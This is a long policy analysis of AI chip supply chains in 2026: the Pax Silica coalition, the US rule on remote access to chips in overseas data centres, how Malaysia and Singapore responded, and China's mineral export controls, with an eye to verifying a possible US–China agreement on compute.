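The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of influence in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), before the chip controls. Trade and communication networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use it, can watch what passes through the hub and cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that one guard can observe every cell, and the second the chokepoint effect.

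Their main example is SWIFT, the organisation whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its oil. Because SWIFT is in Belgium, the disconnection needed European law as well as American pressure. The United States had the same problem ten years later with ASML, which is in the Netherlands.

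A state that supplies chips can monitor buyers through licence applications, which name the buyer and the intended use, and can cut a buyer off by refusing the licence. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, extends the idea to companies, arguing that control of bottlenecks can give them and states power that does not come from military strength. However, a company usually wants to sell, so its government has to make the bottleneck a political tool.

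The usual objection to cutting states off from chips or payment networks is that the targets look for substitutes, which weakens the power to cut them off. Sastry and colleagues raise this objection about chips. Russia began to build its own payment messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians threatened to cut it off from SWIFT. China has responded to chip controls by subsidizing its domestic industry and imposing its own export controls.

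Allies look for substitutes too. The European Commission proposed a second Chips Act, as part of a package on "technological sovereignty", shortly before it joined the American supply-chain grouping (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The objection is strong over decades but weaker over a few years, since nobody can quickly copy an EUV machine. Control of chips may therefore help a government bring about an AI agreement soon, but it cannot guarantee that the agreement will last.

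Tighter export controls can leave a supplier state knowing less about its rival's compute, which an agreement on compute would have to measure. A buyer reveals something about its plans when it applies for a licence, but if it expects a refusal, it may turn to smugglers and reveal nothing.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The 2023 arrangement involved three governments and covered a narrow set of machines. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched on 12 December 2025, covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. The EU describes its declaration as not legally binding. The declaration does not list banned exports or create a court or inspectors.

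Governments have published at least two versions of the declaration. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the launch text, while Lithuania's government has published a milder *Pax Silica Declaration*.

| Subject | Text from the launch | Milder text |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | Reduce "coercive dependencies" | Reduce "excessive dependencies" |
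| Protecting sensitive technology | Coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" | Cooperate on enforcement; no mention of such countries |
| Unfair competition | "State-backed overcapacity" | "Overcapacity" |
| Networks and data centres | Only trusted ones, free from the control of countries of concern | Trusted ones |

Neither version names China, but the changes remove most of the phrases that clearly refer to it. It is unclear which governments signed which version. A state that trades heavily with China would find the milder version easier to accept, and that version requires even less of its signatories.

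US officials have described the purpose of Pax Silica in different tones. At its launch, the State Department described the initiative as "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies*. At the second summit in June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said it existed to keep these technologies "in trusted hands", as Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reports. His phrase implies that some others are not trusted. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition to compete with China, which seems more candid.

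### Who signed and who only attended

Seven states signed at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some early reports, including NE Global's, implied that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates had also signed. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists only the seven as launch signatories and records Qatar and the Emirates as the eighth and ninth to sign. Taiwan, Canada, the European Commission and the OECD sent guests to the launch.

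Greece and India later joined Pax Silica. In June 2026 the EU, the Netherlands and Germany were among nine or ten new signatories (reports differ on the number). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, the latest total available.

A smaller group of ten states went further in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, promising to protect sensitive technologies from "hostile actors" and to guard ports, communications and energy systems. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They also plan five working groups. On the day of the declaration, the US Commerce Department released new chip rules aimed at Chinese companies' data centres in third countries.

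Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within the week. But on 3 December Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still reported ten signatories and raised questions about how Washington would finance and monitor its plans, including a proposed $250 million fund. So the Netherlands, where ASML is based, had apparently not yet accepted the part of the project that deals most directly with protecting technology.

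### Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

Taiwan has the most important chip factories, but its position in the coalition is the least formal. On 27 January 2026 it signed a joint statement with the United States that "endorse[s] the principles" of the Pax Silica declaration and promises close coordination with its signatories. Focus Taiwan reported that the statement left open whether Taiwan would ever sign the declaration. In June a Taiwanese deputy minister attended the summit as a "non-signatory participant". Most Pax Silica members do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which probably explains this arrangement better than any Taiwanese reluctance to sign.

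President Lai Ching-te welcomed the cooperation, and Taiwan's Presidential Office published his remarks on "non-red" supply chains, meaning ones without China. Taiwan can apply controls without signing anything, and American law applies to TSMC anyway. An agreement that included China would be more awkward, because Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would object to its being a party. But inspectors could hardly count the world's AI chips without TSMC's records.

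The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica but waited to sign until the EU was ready to join. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026), Sjoerdsma presents membership as a way to keep the country's leading role in chips and strengthen its trading position. China remains a vital market for ASML, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, so the Dutch had reason to seek the protection of a larger group.

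The EU attached conditions to its participation in Pax Silica. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, participation does not affect the EU's export controls or its freedom to regulate, and the Commission intended to ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without restriction. Although it is home to ASML, the EU was bargaining partly as a dependent buyer. France and others had worried that the United States might divide the member states. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports a broader criticism, that Europe was giving up autonomy for a place in an American system of export controls.

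South Korea signed both declarations but avoids presenting them as directed against China. A source familiar with the November talks stressed to Korea JoongAng Daily that the text did not single out any country (*Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact*). This caution makes sense because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China. In October 2022 they needed American permission to keep supplying these factories with equipment, and Washington gave them a one-year exemption, which it later extended. A South Korean promise to restrict sales to China could therefore hurt South Korean companies both as sellers of memory and as owners of factories in China.

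### Is there anything on AI risk?

The Pax Silica declaration contains no commitment on dangerous AI capabilities, accidents or loss of control. Its signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems" matter for security, but they do not promise to test models, report incidents or limit what companies build. The San Francisco Declaration presents the danger as hostile actors stealing or acquiring the technology. One of the proposed working groups will cover AI security and resilience, which could include some safety work, though the reported text does not require it.

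Thirty-five countries signed the related Declaration on AI Opportunity, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration does not forbid signatories from joining an agreement on AI risk. But a government that wanted supplier states to enforce safety rules would have to persuade them to adopt a purpose that Pax Silica currently lacks.

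### Could the same coalition serve an agreement with China?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the compute in their largest data centres. Supplier states could help verify the limit by comparing what their companies had sold with what each side declared. They could also offer China more chips while it complied and withhold them if it cheated. Farrell and Newman describe both powers, and the coalition already has the legal tools to use them.

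But China would need to believe that the chips would keep coming if it complied, and the coalition's declared purpose gives it little reason to. Tseng reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by objecting to "exclusive groupings". Washington also could not make the promise alone. If the deal included ASML machines, the Dutch government would have to issue the licences, and Pax Silica does not oblige it to.

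Enforcement would also be lopsided. The Netherlands or Taiwan might refuse to supply China after a breach, but it is hard to imagine either cutting off the United States, on which both depend for security and for parts of their own chip industries. Beijing could reasonably conclude that only China would face punishment under such an agreement. More neutral record-keeping by suppliers would partly answer this objection, because both sides could use the same figures even if the penalties remained unequal.

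The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union helped found it in the 1970s, after India used imported nuclear technology for a bomb test. The two rivals cooperated because they wanted to deny the technology to others. An AI version might restrict chip exports to third parties that both the United States and China consider dangerous, but it would not limit either of them.

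CoCom, the Western committee that kept technology from the Soviet bloc, is closer to the present coalition. Its members dissolved it in 1994, and Russia joined its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, two years later. A coalition formed to deny technology to a state can therefore be replaced by one that includes that state. But this change followed the end of the Cold War, and because Wassenaar decides by consensus, Russia was later able to obstruct new controls.

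Pax Silica and talks with China can at least coexist. Xi still discussed AI with Trump when they met in Shenzhen four days after the San Francisco signing. Supplier states could support a US–China agreement by keeping sales records that both sides trust and by promising China in advance which licences they would issue if it complied. They would have to make those promises outside Pax Silica, whose members have so far organised to compete with China.

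## The US chip rule of November 2026 and the states that depend on others for compute

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American AI chips can rent time on them in other countries. A US rule against this took effect on 19 November 2026. It gives Washington some control over chips that foreign companies already own, which matters to any country hosting these chips that hopes to negotiate about AI independently.

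A Chinese company can use rented chips overseas by logging in from Beijing. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) describes a reported case in which engineers from a Chinese company took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, developed models on American chips there and planned to take the results home. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The first figure is slightly higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of a fifth.

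The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, issued the rule as an interim final rule, which applies while the public can still comment. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, takes this odd wording as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

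### The limit on data centres

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it has reason to know that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the chips' summed processing performance. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

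About 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to cross the 12 million TPP limit. By Nvidia's published figures, an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. TPP multiplies the trillions of operations per second by their bit length, so one H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP, and 757 of them have 11,984,824. The result agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750 chips, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. The per-chip figure is also consistent with BIS's January 2026 rule, which lists the H200, a chip with the same processing speed and more memory, among those below 21,000 TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so about 334 of them cross the limit.

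The limit is about 95 eight-chip H100 servers, or 760 chips, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. WilmerHale notes that the previous rule would have let companies export more than twice as much as a low-volume order, without a licence.

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 100 H100s to each of eight Chinese companies. Each tenant is far below the limit, but BIS adds their access together, and the 800 chips have almost 12.7 million TPP. Moving half of them to a second site would not help if the two sites worked as one linked pool. Renting the chips to a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese one would not help either, because the rule also covers indirect access.

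An operator that begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence even if it bought its chips years ago, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Suppliers must also ask data centres who owns their customers. If a data centre won't answer, the supplier must presume that the restrictions apply unless it can resolve the doubt.

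The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, but not any system that generates text, images or software. This part of the rule also applies to American companies' data centres abroad.

BIS may be on weak legal ground. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such rentals, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also maintains that its older rules required a licence in some cases, such as when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". A court might narrow the rule, but a data centre that needs Nvidia's next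 chips would be taking a big risk by ignoring it until then.

### Licences by country

Under a separate part of the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whatever the chips are for. BIS thinks chips in these countries are more likely than usual to end up in China. The table, which draws mainly on A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), compares these countries with other destinations.

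| Destination | Licence needed? | How BIS judges applications |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports monthly | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless only preapproved companies are involved | Presumes approval |
| Countries in two older US control groups, apart from close partners | Yes | Presumes approval |
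| China and Macau | Yes | Case by case for some less powerful chips; otherwise presumes refusal |
| Other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| Most other countries | Only if the data centre exceeds the limit for Chinese and other listed customers | Case by case |

For the five countries, BIS will consider US security, how well each country enforces export controls, and how closely it works with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result as a two-tier market. Amazon can bring chips to its Singapore data centre by filing reports, while a Singaporean competitor has to wait for a licence.

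The Emirates do better because the United States promised them favourable treatment in a separate rule in July 2026. Their buyers may still need permission but can expect to get it.

US controls also affect countries that design their own chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a foundry now needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips, wherever they are going, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Only companies based in Taiwan or in two groups of favoured countries can be authorized. Israel is outside those groups, so if an Israeli start-up without prior approval orders an AI chip from TSMC for use in Israel, TSMC needs a licence from BIS before it can hand over the chip.

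Singapore and Israel had both signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations, but signing evidently did not secure either country a general exemption.

### The end of the country tiers

The rule also repeals BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers, with easy access for close allies, almost none for embargoed states, and quantity limits for most of the world. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

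The repeal benefits most middle-tier countries because they no longer face a quota, but under the quota their governments at least knew how much they could plan to buy. The new rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Washington has now had three policies on chip exports in 22 months, which is less time than it takes to recover the cost of a data centre.

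BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status for the whole country, and it can blacklist the companies involved. Export controls usually punish companies, but import restrictions could hurt a country's other industries too, so a host government has a strong reason to enforce US rules in its data centres.

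### Megaspeed

The company most closely associated with the rule is Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore and runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China. The company denies this.

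Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports linked him to a former Megaspeed executive. The rule appeared within days, though officials had presumably started on it earlier. The Commerce Department had already faced criticism for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

Megaspeed has been accused of shipping restricted chips to China without a licence, which was already illegal, and of renting Chinese companies time on chips in Malaysia, which was generally thought to be legal until November. BIS now disputes that some of these rental arrangements were legal. If Megaspeed only rented out its chips, its business mainly shows that the old controls had a gap. If it shipped chips to China, better enforcement of the old controls might have been enough.

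The case remains unresolved. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. American officials checked chips on Megaspeed's premises that June. Malaysia is investigating the local subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US justice department and FBI did little to help its inquiries despite repeated requests. The complaint especially concerned the American server maker Super Micro. It is awkward for the United States, whose rule threatens other governments for poor enforcement.

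### Malaysia and Singapore comply

Malaysia quickly decided to comply with the American rules. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should follow them and that the government would notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He was less willing to accept the accusation of illegal re-exports behind the rules. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* quotes him as saying that Malaysia had seen no evidence of such re-exports and "cannot simply accuse" anyone.

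A week later Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that the United States had blacklisted.

Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the total. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, identifies projects that rely on Chinese demand as the ones at risk. But the damage to the wider economy looks modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is delayed. Defying Washington could hurt Malaysia's economy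 far more, because record exports, driven by demand for AI-related products, have helped it grow.

Singapore tried to negotiate, and its ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials make checks in Singapore, according to *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics. He also distinguished chips that companies invoice through Singapore from chips that they use there. Nvidia recorded 22% of its chip revenue in Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips were used there, so most of the trade passes through Singapore only in invoices. On 17 November Josephine Teo, the digital minister, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access.

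### What a host can bargain with

Singapore had something to offer because American officials cannot enter a data centre there without local consent. BIS can threaten the supplier and the operator, but it needs help from the host government or someone inside the data centre to find out whether the chips are still there. BIS also considers cooperation on enforcement when it judges licences, so a host government that helps can hope for more favourable decisions.

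Countries that host data centers would also matter in a US–China agreement to limit compute. If negotiators counted only chips inside China, they would miss the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. To count those, inspectors would need permission from Malaysia and other host countries, even though these countries make none of the leading AI chips.

But this bargaining power is easy to lose. Tenants can move to another country, and a host that falls out with Washington will be left with ageing chips it cannot replace. Amir also says that Western companies dominate large-scale computing in Malaysia, and those companies have to obey American law wherever they operate. The five countries could ask for better terms together, but each has a reason to settle first and attract its neighbours' customers. Singapore was discussing its own arrangements the day after the announcement.

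A country could instead act as a broker between the United States and China. It needs no chips to host talks, and Singapore has already led joint tests of AI agents. But enforcing the American rule makes that role harder, because Chinese officials may not see a government as neutral if it helps the United States check on Chinese tenants.

### Choosing a supplier

The United Arab Emirates signed the same two declarations as Singapore but, unlike Singapore, got a presumption of approval. The difference seems to come from the Emirates' own arrangement with Washington and from where American officials think chips are leaking, rather than from membership of a coalition. Other governments may find such an arrangement hard to copy, and any that secured one would have to keep the favour of each new US administration.

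Some states might buy Chinese chips instead of American ones. They would then not need American licences, but Chinese chips are mostly weaker, and the buyers would depend on China rather than the United States.

States can depend on other countries for models as well as chips. In June 2026, foreign nationals briefly lost access to Anthropic's models. A data centre that cannot get new chips can keep using its old ones for years, but a ministry that uses a model over the internet loses it when the connection ends. The November rule removed the American licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but this helps only if a company is willing to share them. Openly released models are safer in this respect because a government can keep a copy, though it still needs chips to run it.

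### Could the bridge powers build their own?

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues proposed a more ambitious answer in their 2025 Oxford blueprint. They want "bridge powers", meaning states other than the United States and China, to develop advanced AI together. This would give members a model that no foreign company could switch off, and perhaps more influence in AI negotiations.

The blueprint's compute figures are discouraging. In its chart, the G7 countries other than the United States together have only about a fourteenth as much compute as the United States. Even if those six countries gave every chip they had to the project, an American effort using 8% of the country's compute would be larger. Epoch AI's newer and broader data are more encouraging, as all countries other than the United States and China together have about a quarter as much compute as the United States. But that total includes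 Malaysia and the Emirates, and some of the compute belongs to American companies or is rented to Chinese customers, so no coalition could simply pool it all.

The project would need only one very large data centre that its members controlled, not a match for the whole American stock. Most of the chips would have to be new because the existing ones are scattered and in use. At an assumed price of $30,000 per H100-class chip, a site with 200,000 of them, like Colossus, would cost $6 billion. Megaspeed alone spent $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips, so a group that included Germany and Japan could surely afford that. Buildings, power and staff would add a great deal to the cost. The leading companies have also built larger sites since Colossus. Closing the whole gap in the blueprint's chart, a million H100-equivalents, would cost $30 billion for chips alone. Closing the actual gap would cost far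 more because the chart leaves out most of the world's chips.

Supply worries me more than money.

The six countries have no company that designs a leading AI chip, so the project would have to buy from Nvidia or another American firm, or design its own chip and order it from TSMC, which uses American tools. Both options are open at the moment, because the rule requires no licence for shipments to the G7 countries and their chip designers can qualify as authorized. But BIS can add countries to its list, and the project would depend on American permission for its chips while competing with American AI companies for customers.

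The Netherlands and South Korea would change this balance if they joined. The United States needs ASML's machines and South Korean memory, so it would have to expect retaliation if it cut the project off. The threat is limited because halting either supply would also stop production of the project's own chips, but it might still make Washington hesitate. Malaysia and Brazil could not make a comparable threat.

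Pooling therefore suits the countries that are already best placed. If the coalition put its data centre in Malaysia, it would need American licences, so it would probably choose Europe or Japan. Poorer members might get access to the finished model, but they would depend on the coalition for it.

### Equal partners or licence holders?

States that depend on others for compute could be equal members of agreements on warnings or testing, because taking part does not require chips. Australia could send and receive incident reports on the same terms as the United States, and Kenya has already written tasks for joint tests.

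A state with few chips gives up little by accepting a limit on compute, and its supplier can impose conditions whether or not the state signs an agreement. Malaysia had no vote on the November rule and agreed to comply before it had received a full explanation. States that host data centers, such as Malaysia and Singapore, could negotiate over inspections, and could ask for more in a coalition with the Netherlands and South Korea. Most other dependent states would have to join agreements largely on the supplier's terms.

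These states would be in a stronger position if they knew what was in their own data centres. For American-owned sites in the five countries, exporters must send BIS monthly reports that name the buyer and its parent company and give the type, number and TPP of the chips. Malaysia's trade ministry, by contrast, still had no details of its operators' Chinese customers when The Straits Times questioned it for *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says that operators never had to disclose this, and that those who only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips.

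Malaysia plans to make data centres declare their electricity use and the chips they import, and expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027. A Malaysian register of these chips could be valuable to a US–China agreement, since Beijing might trust Malaysian figures more than American ones. But the planned duty to declare chips covers only those under US export controls. Malaysia would have to count Chinese chips as well before either side could use the register to check the other.

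## China's hold on minerals and its own chip industry

China depends on other states for its best AI chips, but it supplies several materials that those states' electronics factories depend on. In 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary (not recycled) gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It was also the largest producer of germanium. Rare earths are 17 metals used in products from electric cars to weapons. Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025), a Turkish report, puts China's share at about 69% of their production and 85% of processing capacity.

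This makes China a supplier state as well as a dependent one, though its hold is much stronger on some materials than on others. Almost nobody else makes primary gallium, but most antimony is mined in other countries. AI processors are made mainly of silicon. Gallium is used in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). A shortage would probably hurt the makers of weapons and of the equipment around AI chips long before it stopped TSMC from making the chips.

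### Which controls are in force

China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the first broad American chip controls. It has added to the restrictions several times since, usually soon after an American measure.

| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences, from August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, later antimony | In force |
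| Military ban, December 2024 | Civilian-and-military ("dual-use") goods for US military users or purposes | In force |
| Ban on other exports to the US, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences, April 2025 | Seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 rules | Five more rare earths, processing technology, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

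The licences that remain in force can be just as disruptive as a ban. Yttrium, one of the seven rare earths that China put under licence in April 2025, protects turbine blades in aircraft engines and gas power plants. China's exports of yttrium oxide have fallen to about two-fifths of their 2023–24 average, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*, which relays figures from Bloomberg and other outlets. Japan received 4,000 kg in September 2026, down from 51,000 kg a year earlier, and the European price was about 125 times the Chinese one. Japan makes some of the chipmaking machines that China cannot buy freely, so quietly delaying licences gives Beijing some leverage over a member of the export-control coalition.

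### How the October 2025 rules reached foreign factories

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry published rules that applied to goods made abroad. *China suspends rare-earth export control measures, easing key flashpoint* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that the rules covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. Foreign companies would have needed licences from the ministry, according to Ekonomim.

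If a Japanese company sold an American factory a $10,000 electric motor whose magnets contained $10 worth of Chinese rare earths, it would need Beijing's permission. The rare earths would make up 0.1% of the motor's value, just enough to meet China's threshold. The United States had long applied the same kind of rule to machines with American parts, though its usual threshold for China was 25%. Chinese officials could not inspect the motor, but they could cut off rare earths to a company that sold without permission.

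President Trump replied by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. Three weeks after the rules appeared, he and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules and the part of its minerals ban that applied to the United States. The United States lowered some tariffs and postponed a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones. Neither government repealed its measures, so both could bring them back quickly.

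### The deadline in November 2026

The suspension of the minerals ban was due to end on 27 November 2026. On 9 November, China extended the pause on its October 2025 rules by two months. A week later, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and that it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

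On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China nevertheless extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the decision a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that China had only extended a suspension of restrictions aimed at the United States, and had kept its general licensing and the military ban. The dates support her caution, since the first suspension lasted a year and this one lasts two months, ending just after the tariff truce expires on 10 January.

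On 25 November Washington announced plans for tariffs on several trading partners, including 20% on China. On 30 November China, citing national security, said it would require export licences for certain robots, their joints and their software from 29 December (UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026)). The timing suggests that China was responding to the chip rule. If so, it chose a response that would annoy American robot makers without breaking the truce.

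### Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, packages chips in Dongguan in southern China, and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States had put on its trade blacklist. In late September 2025 Washington announced the ownership rule that it later postponed in Busan. The rule would have extended the American export restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

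The same month, the Dutch government barred Nexperia from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year, because it feared that Wingtech would move the technology to China. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and placed Wingtech's shares under independent management. Beijing responded by banning exports of the chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers began to run short of them.

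The two governments settled their part of the dispute within weeks. The Dutch suspended their order in November 2025 and China eased its export ban, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). But the court kept its measures in place, and the company has split in practice. Its Chinese units stopped taking instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025. They have since been approving Chinese suppliers of silicon wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

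Chinese and Dutch courts have issued conflicting orders. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries for three years. In November a Dutch court told Wingtech to withdraw certain claims from the Chinese litigation, with penalties of up to €300 million, and Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Each side is also suing the other for more than $1 billion. Wingtech says the court-appointed managers proposed that it keep the Chinese operations and give up control of the rest. The managers deny planning to divide the company (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

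The Netherlands can halt the world's supply of EUV machines, yet it suspended its order over Nexperia within about two months, once a shortage of cheap chips threatened European car factories. Controlling one chokepoint evidently does not protect a supplier state where its own industries rely on foreign suppliers. The outcome also suggests that governments can reverse their orders faster than companies can repair a supply chain.

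### How much computing power China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, the figure would be about 1%, and it could stay there until 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches 4% using a different method, which assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026. That assumption looks high, because the research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of the year, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). At that pace, the full-year total would be about 1.1 million.

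Estimates of who supplies China's AI chips vary widely. IDC gives Nvidia 34% of the 2 million AI chips shipped there in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28%. TrendForce, another research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of the market for high-end chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports that forecast along with two estimates of Nvidia's share: 8% from the investment bank Bernstein and zero from Nvidia's chief executive.

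| Estimate for 2026 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei's output of computing power compared with Nvidia's | Under 4%; about 1% with only Chinese memory |
| Council on Foreign Relations | The same, on generous assumptions | 4% |
| IDC | Share of AI chips shipped in China, January–June | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% |
| TrendForce | Chinese suppliers' share of high-end chips sold in China | Nearly 90% |
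| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of the Chinese market | 8% |

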